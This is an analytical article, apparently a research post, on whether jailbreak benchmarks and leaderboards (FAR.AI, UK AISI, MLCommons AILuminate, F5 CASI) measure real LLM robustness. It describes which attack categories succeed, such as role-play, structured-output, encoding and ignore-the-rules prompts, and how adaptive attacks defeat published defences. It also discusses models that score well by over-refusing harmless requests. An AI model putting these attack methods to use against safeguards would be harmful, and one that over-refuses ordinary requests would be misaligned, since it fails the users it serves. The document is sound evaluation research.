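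The leaderboard data show a similar effect. In the four domains where random search had found jailbreaks, the modelled cost was $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. Without the first check, it rose to $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. The attacks and models are the same in both calculations, so the estimated cost depends heavily on how sensibly the attacker is assumed to spend.

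Timm and colleagues found the same ranking of models under every setting they tried, but the ranking of domains changed. Cyber was the cheapest of the four domains in which to jailbreak Grok by average spending, at $24, and the most expensive for an attacker who stops at the first success, at $206. The leaderboard is therefore better evidence about which model is easier to jailbreak than about which domain is.

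### What a search that finds nothing can show

A search with no successes can't show that no jailbreak exists, but it can limit how common they are. If a share $q$ of all possible candidates would work, the chance that $n$ random ones all fail is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives a useful approximation, called the rule of three:

$$q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 3,000 candidates all fail, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of such candidates work. An attacker would then have to try more than 1,000 on average to find one that works. At $5 each, the expected cost is more than $5,000.

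Timm and colleagues use the same rule with 1,000 random candidates. None worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the success rate is probably below 0.3%, and an attacker should expect to try at least 334 candidates to find one that works. For the total to reach $14,200, each candidate would have to cost about $43. But FAR.AI spent about $5 per candidate on Gemini and less than $4 on Grok, and those figures cover all five domains.

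The $14,200 limit seems to include the full 103 tests for every candidate, even though an attacker would drop most failures after eight. In the researchers' checks, the limit stays between $13,900 and $14,200 whether the attacker first tries each candidate on no goals, one goal or thirty. The number of goals should change the cost a great deal when almost no candidates pass this first stage. If the attacker paid for only eight tests per candidate, the limit would be closer to $1,100. The same $14,200 also appears for biology on Grok and Gemini, which suggests the calculation ignores price differences between models.

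FAR.AI claims that costs vary more than a hundredfold, but it compares the $58 cost of a search that dropped failing candidates early with a limit that apparently assumes no early dropping. A fairer comparison assumes that the attacker always runs every test on every candidate. The two strongest models then cost at least 15 to 20 times as much to break as Grok, and at least two to seven times as much as Gemini. The gap in jailbreak rates is similar, with 6.3% of random candidates working on Grok, 1.8% on Gemini, and less than 0.3% on the two strongest models.

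These are minimum gaps, and the real ones could be much larger. If none of the 100 million combinations works on Claude Fable 5, random searching will never find one that does. The limit also applies only to attackers who search this way. Someone with a better method could find a jailbreak for less than $14,200, or less than $1,100.

In a refreshed benchmark, once a model resists every candidate, its estimated cost depends only on how many candidates the testers tried and the prices they assumed. Doubling the number of candidates would double that estimate, and the model would appear to have become twice as robust.

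### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures how long its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. For requests related to biological misuse, it compares two leading systems released six months apart. The earlier system took 10 minutes of expert time and the later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, all released by October 2025.

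Part of that difference comes from what attackers already knew. The expert broke the first system with a publicly known weakness, so the 10 minutes don't include the time somebody else spent discovering it. The second system required a new attack. Blocking known attacks is an improvement, but the time needed to break a system can drop from hours to minutes as soon as somebody publishes a jailbreak for it.

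A single search is also a noisy measurement. If the chance of success were constant from minute to minute and the two systems were equally hard to break, the second would take at least three times as long as the first in one case out of four. It would take at least 40 times as long in only about one case in 41, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the institute chose this pair as an example of progress, which makes a lucky result somewhat more likely than one in 41.

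In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) calls expert time a "pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones. One model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Recent models from different companies took from around 30 minutes to five hours to break. An average across kinds of harm or companies would therefore depend mainly on which ones the testers included.

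The attackers also improved during the two years of testing. Davies says that whenever defenders made progress, his team developed more sophisticated attacks. The team could therefore do more in seven hours than it could earlier, so the time experts took may understate how much the best safeguards have improved.

### When the target is more capable than the attacker

Many automated tests use a language model as the attacker, and its ability relative to the target's affects the results. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets, and measured their capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of academic knowledge and reasoning. Each attacker used four published methods on 50 of HarmBench's goals, with up to 25 tries per goal.

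Models often refuse to write jailbreaks, which would make a capable attacker look weak. The researchers avoided this by fine-tuning 22 downloadable models on about 1,500 harmful examples until they no longer refused. Models with higher exam scores tended to have higher average attack success across the targets, with a rank correlation above 0.84 (1 would mean identical rankings).

More capable targets were harder to break. Panfilov and colleagues took the highest success rate any attacker achieved against each target. This rate declined slowly as the targets' exam scores approached 62%, the strongest attacker's score, and fell quickly beyond that. They conclude that success depends mainly on the capability gap between attacker and target, and that an attacker of fixed ability, including a human, may become ineffective as targets improve.

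Evidence from the UK AI Security Institute seems to conflict with this. Using attacks from the Gray Swan competition, the institute found that models' capability explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness. It attributes differences in safeguards mostly to how much effort companies put into them.

The two results are easier to reconcile if capability matters most when the attacker is weak. The competition's attackers were people, many of them skilled, who could adapt to whichever model they faced. In Panfilov and colleagues' study, the attackers were mostly mid-sized downloadable models, and closed models such as OpenAI's o3 were used only as targets. The most capable targets had therefore also been safety-trained by the largest companies, so the study can't fully separate the effects of capability and safety training. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better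 than their exam scores predicted. The researchers attribute this to heavy safety training, which fits the institute's explanation.

The forecast about human attackers is much less certain. Panfilov and colleagues use an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8% to represent a human attacker, but an academic exam doesn't measure skill at finding jailbreaks, and people can also use AI models.

For benchmarks, the choice of attack model is the more immediate problem. If testers keep the same one for years, its success rate will probably fall as the targets become more capable, even if an up-to-date attacker could still break them. Switching to the newest model can also weaken a test, because newer models may refuse to attack. Jain and colleagues list refusals by the attacking model among the limits of their benchmark, and such refusals may partly explain why GPT-5.4 won so much less often than Opus. If a company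 trains the attack model to refuse such work, the attack success rate could therefore fall for every target without any of them becoming more robust.

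## Can scores be compared from one release to the next?

Between two releases of a refreshed benchmark, the maintainers may replace the attack model, the attacks, the seed goals and the judge, while developers replace their own models. Any of these changes can raise or lower the attack success rate (ASR), so readers can't tell from the ASR alone which one was responsible.

Suppose a company's old model had an ASR of 20% on last year's prompts, and its new model has an ASR of 20% on this year's. It looks as if nothing has changed. The maintainers then also run the old model on this year's prompts, so that both models are scored on the same set.

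| | Last year's prompts | This year's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 40% |
| New model | not tested | 20% |

The old model fails twice as often on the new prompts as on the old ones, so the new prompts are harder for it. The new model fails half as often as the old model on the new prompts. Its failure rate there is therefore the same as the old model's on the old prompts, so comparing the two scores hides the improvement.

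Even this comparison can mislead. If the old model's developers trained it on last year's prompts, this year's prompts may be less familiar to it without being harder. Attackers have also had an extra year to study the old model, so this year's attacks may work better on it than on the new model. Testing the new model on last year's prompts would help. An ASR of 10% on those prompts would suggest a general improvement, whereas 20% would suggest that its developers had mainly patched this year's techniques.

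### Three ways to link two releases

Rerunning old models, as in the example, is the most direct method. It works best for models that anyone can download, since a saved copy doesn't change. Companies withdraw hosted models, and they can change the filters around a model without changing its name. Chao and colleagues listed reliance on changing commercial services among the reasons other researchers could not reproduce jailbreak results. An old model can also become useless for comparison, because once it fails on nearly every goal, attacks can get much stronger without raising its ASR.

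Maintainers can avoid rerunning old models by carrying some prompts over from one release to the next, because they already have the old models' results on those prompts. But with 50 shared prompts, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points at an ASR of 20%. If the shared prompts have leaked and new models have learned to refuse them, the ASR on those prompts will fall, and maintainers may mistake this for greater robustness.

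Maintainers can also divide each model's score by that of a fixed reference model tested on the same release. If harder attacks double every model's ASR, the ratios stay the same, but attacks rarely affect all models in the same proportion. In JailbreakBench's 2024 results, the GCG attack succeeded on 80% of goals against Vicuna and 3% against Llama 2, while a newer attack succeeded on 89% against Vicuna and 90% against Llama 2. With Llama 2 as the reference, Vicuna's relative score would have dropped from about 27 to about 1, although its ASR had hardly changed.

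Rankings can be easier to preserve than scores, and the rebuilt Jailbreak Distillation set kept most of the original ranking of models. But a stable ranking can't show whether models as a group are becoming safer.

### Three MLCommons releases in a year

These problems have arisen with the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) introduced version 0.5 as a draft in October 2025. Version 0.7 followed in February 2026 and version 1.0 in the autumn, about half a year later than planned.

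Versions 0.5 and 1.0 both measure the resilience gap by testing each seed goal in plain words and under attack, with the same judge. Within one release, this separates the effect of the attacks from a model's tendency to respond unsafely without them.

| | Version 0.5 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 39, anonymous | 8, named |
| Seed goals | 1,200 | 264 |
| Kinds of hazard | 12 | 11 |
| Attacks analysed | At least 19 | 11 |
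| Judge | One language model | Several language models |
| Unsafe responses to plain requests | 20.11% | 11.08% |
| Unsafe responses under attack | 39.93% | 18.65% |
| Resilience gap | 19.8 points | 7.57 points |

All of these models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. The gap fell by more than half, but Maple and colleagues warn against reading this as rapid progress, because the models, seeds, attacks and judge all changed. Outsiders can't check by following one model across the two releases, because the models' names were withheld in version 0.5.

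### Choosing the seeds

The 1,200 seeds in version 0.5 came from a public demonstration set for AILuminate, MLCommons's ordinary safety benchmark. For version 1.0, the researchers wanted requests that most models refuse, so that the attacks would have safeguards to break. They started with about 12,000 public practice prompts and selected seeds in three steps:

1. They ran the prompts on 12 models and kept those that produced an unsafe verdict from at least two.
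2. Within each hazard, they took the 75 remaining prompts with the most safe responses.
3. Two people chose 24 of those 75, preferring short, clear requests that would be easy to turn into attacks.

In version 0.5, models gave unsafe responses to 24.8% of plain requests about violent crime, the third-highest rate of the 12 hazards. In version 1.0 the rate was 1.56%, the lowest of the 11. The version 1.0 test used 24 seeds and eight models, so that rate represents three unsafe responses out of 192.

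This rate is surprisingly low, because every seed had produced at least two unsafe verdicts from the 12 screening models, a rate of 17% or more. The eight models in the final test may be safer. But some of the screening verdicts were probably false alarms, most of which wouldn't recur in a second run.

The choice of seeds also affects the resilience gap. Under attack, the unsafe rates for the 11 hazards were fairly close, between 14.78% and 22.66%. The gaps varied much more widely, from −2.64 to 15.11 points, mainly because the rates on plain requests differed. Violent crime had the largest gap, even though its unsafe rate under attack was below average.

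The new seeds are unlikely to explain why the gap shrank. Choosing seeds that most models refuse should widen the gap, because attacks then have more room to make results worse. The loss of one hazard, specialised advice on subjects such as medicine and law, is also an unlikely explanation, because its gap in version 0.5 was 20.3 points, close to the average.

### The mix of attacks

Goel and colleagues gave every attack equal weight, although the two strongest had a large effect and the weakest almost none. They point out that including weak attacks dilutes the overall result. Adding or dropping a few weak attacks would therefore have changed the gap even if the models had stayed the same.

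Version 1.0 shows how large this effect could be. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that ask for structured output 32.8%. Four other categories, including encodings and direct commands to ignore the rules, had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, not far above the 11.08% for plain requests. If half of a benchmark's attacks were role-play and the rest had a rate of 13%, the overall rate would be about 24%. The same models would have a rate of about 15% if only a tenth of the attacks were role-play.

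Version 0.7 was an attempt to control the mix of attacks by classifying them. It contained no scores, and MLCommons (2026) announced that it was "not a Benchmark release". Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) describe the classification in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*. They assign each attack to exactly one of 17 types, grouped into eight categories, based on how the prompt manipulates the model. They warn that without such a scheme, an apparent gain in robustness may only reflect a different set of attacks.

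With a stable classification, maintainers can compare releases category by category, or give each category the same weight every time. Either method controls for changes in the mix of attacks, but the attacks within a category can still change in strength. Next year's role-play attack, for example, may be much better than this year's. An attack's strength also depends on its settings. For version 1.0, the researchers tried each attack with a range of settings and kept the settings with the highest success rates on three models. If they spend longer on this for the next release, the same attacks could work more often.

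Version 1.0 also doesn't yet cover all 17 attack types, though it has at least one attack in each of the eight categories. The researchers left one category out of the results because the judge couldn't score its attack properly.

### The mix of models

For version 0.5, the testers worked from a list of the top 100 open models and skipped any that didn't run easily. For version 1.0, they chose the most downloaded models available from Together AI, a hosting company, with at most one model per developer in each of two size classes. They aimed for five models in each class, but two became unavailable when Together AI changed its catalogue shortly after the selection, which left three smaller models and five larger ones.

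The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points. The overall average was 7.57, so the five larger models must have averaged slightly below zero. The two lost models were probably both smaller ones, since all five places for larger models were filled. If their gaps had been like those of the other three smaller models, the overall gap would have been about 10 points. Their absence from a hosting company's catalogue may therefore have lowered the headline result by nearly 3 points.

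Maple and colleagues note that 21 points is close to the 19.8 in version 0.5. This could mean that large models have become more robust while small ones have not. But three models is a small sample, and the published results for version 0.5 don't identify which of the 39 models were small.

One of the three, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, was also at a disadvantage because the researchers had used it to write the prompts for one attack. They discovered the overlap only after the test. They calculate that if Qwen's unsafe rate under attack were 30%, for example, dropping that attack could lower it by no more than 7 points. But the calculation doesn't account for Qwen also being one of the three models they used to choose the settings for all the attacks. Critics of Adversarial NLI had raised a similar objection to scoring a model on examples developed against it.

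### Models that did better under attack

The three larger models with negative resilience gaps in version 1.0 were Google's Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. None of the 39 models in version 0.5 had a negative gap overall. However, all but one of the individual attacks in that release made at least one model safer.

The models may not have understood the altered prompts. This could help explain why encodings had such low success rates, but it fits the results for the three models poorly. Large models should be better at decoding than small ones, yet the small models had the big positive gaps.

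If the models instead refused the attacks because of their form, they should also refuse harmless requests disguised in the same way. Maple and colleagues say they may test separately for refusals triggered by a prompt's form and those triggered by its harmful content. Until they do, a negative gap can't show whether a model would resist an attack it doesn't recognise.

Judge errors could also produce a negative gap. A model might respond to a plain request with a careful discussion of the topic, which the judge wrongly marks as unsafe. Under attack, the same model might refuse in one sentence, which is easier to score. Its measured safety would then be higher under attack, even though both responses were safe.

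Chance also affects the scores, because each model's rate on plain requests comes from only 264 responses. At an unsafe rate of 11%, the margin of error is about 4 points, which is more than the 3.3-point gap for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B.

### What the grades hold constant

MLCommons also converts each model's unsafe-response rate into a grade. It divides the model's rate by that of a reference system:

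$$S^* = \frac{S_{\text{model}}}{S_{\text{reference}}}$$

A ratio of 0.5 or less earns "Very Good", a ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 earns "Good", from 1.5 up to 3 earns "Fair", and 3 or more earns "Poor". "Excellent" is an absolute standard that requires an unsafe rate of at most 0.1%. Each model gets one grade for plain requests and another for its performance under attack.

The reference model is fixed within a release but can change between releases. In version 0.5 it was an unnamed open model, small and reasonably capable. In version 1.0 it is whichever of the three smaller models ranked second on plain requests. A "Good" may therefore correspond to quite different unsafe-response rates from one release to the next.

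Grades also depend on whether a model's rate is divided by the reference system's rate on plain requests or its rate under attack. Maple and colleagues apply the reference "identically" to both conditions, which probably means they divide by the rate on plain requests each time. In version 0.5, 35 of the 39 models got a lower grade under attack. Dividing by the reference system's rate under attack would have cancelled much of that fall.

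Suppose the reference gives unsafe responses to 10% of plain requests. A model that gives them to 20% of attack prompts has a ratio of 2 and a grade of "Fair". In the next release, stronger attacks raise the model's rate to 32%, and its grade falls to "Poor", although neither the model nor the reference has changed. If the ratio used the reference's rate under attack instead, and that rate rose from 16% to 26%, the model's ratios would be 1.25 and 1.23, both "Good". Using the plain rate makes it easy to compare a model's two grades within one release, but the grade under attack then changes with the strength of the attacks.

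### An error rate that doesn't fit the results

Judge errors could also explain some of the difference between releases. Maple and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on 859 responses and report that it missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. For version 0.5, the corresponding figures were 17.1% and 29.7% on 921 items.

The figure of 37.9% can't be right for the benchmark run as a whole. If $u$ is the true share of unsafe responses, $m$ the share of those that the judge misses and $f$ the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags, the judge will report an unsafe rate of

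$$\text{reported rate} = (1-m)\,u + f\,(1-u)$$

A judge that flagged 37.9% of safe responses would report an unsafe rate of 37.9% even if every response were safe ($u = 0$). Any unsafe responses would raise the rate, because the judge flags 83.6% of them. Yet the reported rates were 11.08% for plain requests and 18.65% under attack. Solving the equation for the rate under attack gives a true unsafe share of −42%, which is impossible.

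Version 0.5 has the same problem. Its judge supposedly flagged 29.7% of safe responses as unsafe, but it reported only 20.11% of responses to plain requests as unsafe.

If the judge flags unsafe responses more often than safe ones, its false-alarm rate in version 1.0 was at most 11.08% on plain requests and 18.65% under attack. The 859 responses must therefore be unrepresentative of the run. They came from 15 seeds, 10 attacks and 12 models, and cover fewer than half of the 1,800 possible combinations. None came from two attacks that the researchers added later. The set probably contains an unusually large share of borderline responses, which are harder to judge.

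The human labels are another possible source of error. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses and agreed well on the final verdict, with an agreement score of 0.88. Each remaining response had one labeller. If those labels were too lenient, the judge would appear to raise more false alarms than it did.

A reporting mistake is also possible. If 37.9% were the share of flagged responses that were actually safe, the figure would be consistent with the results. But Maple and colleagues twice define it as the share of safe responses that the judge flagged, and they don't mention that this conflicts with their overall rates.

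### How the judge affects the gap

Without reliable error rates, nobody can correct the scores for the judge's mistakes. Maple and colleagues caution that the unsafe-response rates are not precise, but consider the judge stable enough for relative grades. Errors that affect every model equally largely cancel in a comparison, but Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the errors may vary between models, attacks and hazards, in which case they won't cancel.

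For the resilience gap, the main concern is that the judge may make more mistakes on responses to attacks, which are harder to score, especially when they are encoded or written as fiction. Suppose that 5% of a model's responses are truly unsafe both with and without attacks. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of safe responses to plain requests but 13% of safe responses to attack prompts, the measured gap will be 7.6 points, as large as the whole gap in version 1.0, even though the attacks had no effect. Judge error alone could explain the 21-point gap for the smaller models only if the error rates differed much more, so at least part of that gap is probably real.

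Maple and colleagues recognised this risk when they prepared version 0.7. They said they published no scores partly because they lacked separate judge error rates for each kind of attack, and they listed such rates among the requirements for the next release. Version 1.0 has scores, but its published error rates are still only overall figures.

Even a judge with constant error rates shrinks the measured gap. If it catches 84% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, a real increase of 20 points in the share of unsafe responses appears as 15.8 points. If it wrongly flags 15% of safe ones, the same increase appears as 13.8 points. Replacing the judge between releases can therefore change the measured gap even when the models and attacks stay the same.

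MLCommons replaced both the judge and the labelling procedure. Version 1.0 scores each response separately on whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and whether it gives practical help. For most hazards, a response is labelled unsafe if it gets the highest score on either question. Among the nine people who labelled the first 40 responses, agreement scores on these two questions were 0.54 and 0.63, much lower than on the final verdict. Borderline responses could therefore receive different verdicts in the two releases.

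### What version 1.1 would need

Maple and colleagues plan to use more human labels, a new judge, more attacks and a broader choice of models in version 1.1. They also plan to take the seeds from AILuminate's private prompt set, which should reduce contamination. No version 1.1 or correction to version 1.0 seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

Each change should make the benchmark better, but making them all at once would again leave readers unable to tell why the scores had moved. MLCommons could separate the causes because it has kept the prompts and responses from version 1.0, and the eight models are downloadable:

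- Scoring the stored responses with the new judge would show how much the judge had changed the results, without running any model again.
- Running the eight old models on the new prompts would show how much harder the test had become.
- Running new models on the old prompts would show whether they had improved on both sets.

The published plans for version 1.1 don't include any of these checks. If all the seeds come from the private set, the two releases will share no prompts, and rerunning models will be the only way to compare their scores.

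## Do the scores track real robustness?

People who look up a model's attack success rate (ASR) mostly want to know how well the model would hold up against attackers who had no part in the benchmark. Real robustness here means how much skill, time and money those outsiders would need to break the model. It has to be a matter of degree, because the UK AI Security Institute has jailbroken every model it has tried. If real robustness meant withstanding any attacker with unlimited time, every model so far would fail and there would be nothing for a benchmark to predict. Scores track real robustness if the models that do well on the benchmark are also the hardest for outsiders to break.

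A direct test would be to score a few dozen models on a refreshed benchmark and then pay a new group of attackers to try to break each one. No such study seems to exist, so the evidence is indirect.

### Twelve defences under stronger attack

*The Attacker Moves Second*, accepted at USENIX Security 2026, re-examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, adapted their attacks to each defence. When first published, most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and 71% of the time against PIGuard, the filter that held up best.

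The original tests used either fixed sets of known attacks or general-purpose attack programs run with little computing power. Refreshing the prompts would not necessarily have exposed the problem. A benchmark like HarmBench gets new prompts each time it reruns a standard attack program on a model, but nobody adapts the program to the defence.

Only two of the 12 defences tested in *The Attacker Moves Second*, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. Adaptive attacks beat RPO up to 98% of the time and Circuit Breakers 100% of the time. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether they could break each defence, not how much computing that would take. A defence that failed may therefore still have greatly increased the computing an attack needs. They also warn against comparing the figures across defences, because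 the test sets differed, and accept that filters can stop some unsophisticated attackers.

Even adaptive testing can understate how often outside attackers would succeed. The researchers ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

### A 7% score on fresh prompts

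One of the broken defences, circuit breakers, also appears in the results for Jailbreak Distillation, the method that builds new prompt sets by attacking a few small models. Circuit breaker training is intended to disrupt a model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful text. Zhang and colleagues identify it as the defence used in Llama-3-8B-RR, the version of Llama 3 8B that had an ASR of 7.0%. That model ranked first of ten, ahead of GPT-4o and o1, on prompts that its developers could not have seen.

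Both tests used harmful goals from HarmBench, and different ways of counting explain only part of the gap between 7% and 100%. The 7% is the share of 500 prompts that succeeded, or 35 prompts, while the 100% is probably the share of goals on which the attacker succeeded after many tries. The 500 prompts covered 155 goals, so even if each of the 35 successes had been on a different goal, the ASR by goal would have been only about 23%.

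The two figures may also come from different models, since circuit breakers were originally applied to more than one, and the judges may have differed. These differences would need to have a very large effect to explain the rest of the gap. The more likely explanation is that the Jailbreak Distillation prompts were never selected for getting past this defence. Zhang and colleagues chose prompts that worked on four development models, none of which had circuit breakers.

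Fresh transfer attacks can therefore make a defended model look much safer than it is. The ranking could still be right, since some of the other nine models might have been easier to break, but nobody ran the same adaptive attacks on them. Adding a model with circuit breakers to the development set would probably help, though the next defence would raise the same problem. Zhang and colleagues stress that their method doesn't replace red-teaming.

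### F5's monthly index

F5, a company that sells security products and AI testing, publishes one of the most frequently refreshed leaderboards. Its Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI) gives higher scores to more secure models. F5's *Introducing the CASI Leaderboards* explains that the index accounts for how serious a harm is and how complex an attack must be to succeed, whereas an ordinary ASR counts every success equally. The article gives no formula, so outsiders can't recalculate the scores. F5 also has a commercial interest in low scores, which help sell its testing service.

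F5 says it adds more than 10,000 attack prompts a month. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) reports that AI agents produced a whole month's set for the first time in August 2025. The agents reviewed more than 3,000 publications, identified 300 possible attacks, proposed 20 for researchers to approve and then wrote 10,000 prompts. F5 reported that average scores fell by 12.5%.

CASI scores can change a lot from month to month. The table shows the six models that were in the CASI top ten in both July and August 2026, plus Grok 4.3, which was outside the top ten. Grok 4.3's July score comes from F5 Labs (2026) and its August score from F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not*.

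| Model | July | August | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.08 | 97.62 | +4.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.54 | 97.40 | +4.9 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 83.68 | 94.65 | +11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 82.68 | 92.37 | +9.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81.13 | 93.18 | +12.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 76.08 | 91.68 | +15.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 16.25 | 70.28 | +54.0 |

F5 probably used an easier set of attacks in August or scored the results differently, because seven models from five companies are unlikely to have become more secure in the same month. Nemotron and Qwen are also downloadable, and a saved copy of a model doesn't change. In contrast, three Qwen models each lost between 10 and 18 points from May to June.

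The models' order was much more stable. Of the 15 pairs among the first six models in the table, only GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen changed places. CASI is therefore more useful for comparing models within a month than for following one model over time. The ten CASI scores listed in its archive for February 2026 are also identical to those for April, which is probably a publishing mistake.

### Do the leaderboards agree?

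F5 and FAR.AI appear to disagree about Grok. In July 2026, FAR.AI's leaderboard, which estimates the cost of finding a reusable jailbreak, ranked Grok 4.5 the weakest of four models. By late November, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranked Grok 4.7 High third, at 93.31, just ahead of Claude Opus 5 (93.05) and Claude Fable 5.1 (92.30).

These are different versions of Grok, though. For the versions that both organisations tested, the results agree. In August, F5 Labs scored Grok 4.5 at 45.20, the lowest on its board, and Claude Fable 5 at 98.01, the highest. FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Two leaderboards would order one pair of models the same way half the time by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation when the two models are at opposite ends of F5's board. The other two models that FAR.AI tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were not in F5's August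 top ten, which could mean that they scored lower or that F5 didn't test them.

F5 Labs' scores also agree somewhat with results from human attackers. In Gray Swan's follow-up competition, participants succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro. F5 Labs ranked Opus 4.5 first in December 2025 with a score of 97.81, and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 57.08 in May 2025. This is weaker evidence, because the competition tested only indirect prompt injection and F5's two scores are seven months apart. It is still useful, because people looking for new attacks resemble real outside attackers more than a second automated benchmark would. F5 and FAR.AI both draw on published attacks, so a defence that works only against those could score well on both leaderboards.

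Grok's rise between August and November might reflect better safeguards in version 4.7, but F5's scores for Grok have jumped before. Grok 4 scored 3.32 in August 2025, the lowest score F5 had recorded at that point, and 76.06 in October. When Grok 4.20 later scored 89.61, F5 said it was unclear whether the model's behaviour had changed permanently or xAI had only rewritten its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. A new FAR.AI test of Grok 4.7 would help settle whether the improvement is real.

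Scores also depend on the model's settings. In October 2025, F5 scored Grok 4 Fast at 80.69 with reasoning on and 70.65 with it off. Comparing a model's scores across leaderboards can therefore be misleading, even when both list it under the same name.

Scores also depend on the type of harm tested. FAR.AI tests requests about weapons and cyberattacks, for which companies build special safeguards, while F5 covers common jailbreaks and prompt injection more broadly. The UK institute needed hours to break one model for biological misuse and minutes for other harms, so a company could rank high on one leaderboard and low on the other without either being wrong. Leaderboards that test only prompts also don't measure what attackers can do with access to the model itself. The published summary of Davies's talk says that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, since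 attackers can alter the model and remove its safeguards.

With these differences accounted for, F5 and FAR.AI don't clearly conflict. But they have very few models in common, and their agreement is about large gaps, so it doesn't show that either leaderboard can rank the best models correctly. The one-point gap between Grok 4.7 and Fable 5.1 is small compared with the month-to-month changes in F5's scores, and those changes differ from model to model.

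### Is it just a measure of capability?

A benchmark could separate models reliably while measuring something other than robustness. Earlier research found that scores on many safety benchmarks largely track capability. If jailbreak scores did the same, they would add little information beyond a model's score on an ordinary science exam.

The first Gray Swan competition provides evidence against this. The UK institute found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$). Davies measured capability with GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

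The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between capability and robustness is wide, from about −0.13 to 0.65 if the analysis covered all 22 models in the competition. Capability could therefore explain anywhere from none to about 42% of the variation in robustness scores. Random error in those scores would also make the correlation look weaker than it is. But even 42% would leave most of the variation unexplained, so the scores are unlikely to be measuring only capability.

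In July 2026, the latest flagship models averaged between roughly 38% and 53% on capability tests, but their security scores from F5 Labs (CASI) ranged from 16.25 to 93.08. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zai, was within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8 on capability but had a CASI score of only 46.58.

Capability may also affect the scores in two opposite ways. A more capable model is better at detecting harmful requests but also better at following complicated attacks. F5 Labs argues that small models often resist advanced jailbreaks because they don't understand them. In September 2025, the smallest GPT-5 model scored 86.44, the middle one 84.14 and the largest 82.34, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored about ten points higher than the smaller Haiku 3.5. If the two effects partly cancel, capability could strongly affect resistance to particular attacks even when its overall correlation with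 the scores is weak.

Someone choosing a small model today does get some protection if the model fails to understand an attack. That protection won't last if the developer makes the next version more capable without improving its safeguards.

### Refusing whatever looks like an attack

A model can also get a good score by refusing too much. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is why Llama 2 7B had a relatively low ASR on their prompts. Llama 2 refused many harmless requests in JailbreakBench, which supports their suspicion. Their own benchmark has no harmless requests, so it can't be used to measure how much of any model's score, including Llama-3-8B-RR's 7%, comes from excessive caution.

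F5 publishes five figures for each model. Three measure security, resistance to attack agents, and capability, and the other two are ratios that relate security to capability and cost. None of the five measures how often the model refuses harmless requests. A model that refused everything would do badly on the capability tests, but one that refused only oddly worded or formatted requests might not. The negative resilience gaps in the MLCommons results may also reflect this kind of refusal.

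Refusals of this kind count as robustness against attacks that look strange, but outsiders can also write attacks that look ordinary. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that many of the inputs that got past filters were not obviously malicious, and that the filters could not have caught them without blocking much more harmless text. A benchmark made up mostly of odd-looking prompts will therefore overestimate how well a model that refuses such prompts resists other attackers.

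### Are the jailbroken answers any use?

The errors discussed so far mostly make models look too safe. Scores can also make models look too dangerous if a jailbreak gets a model to comply but makes its answer worse. HarmBench's judge, for instance, counts flawed answers as successes.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, measured this loss of quality in five of the company's own models. The researchers applied 28 jailbreaks to five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly about biology, and compared each model's accuracy with and without each jailbreak. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost only 7.7% when set to think for as long as possible.

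This makes it harder to compare attack success rates (ASRs) between models or over time. Suppose a weak model normally answers 60% of questions correctly and loses a third of that accuracy when jailbroken, while a strong one normally answers 80% correctly and loses 8% of its accuracy. When jailbroken, the weak model answers about 40% correctly and the strong one about 74%. If both have an ASR of 10%, an attacker still gets nearly twice as many correct answers from the strong model. The danger could therefore grow over several years even if the ASR stays the same.

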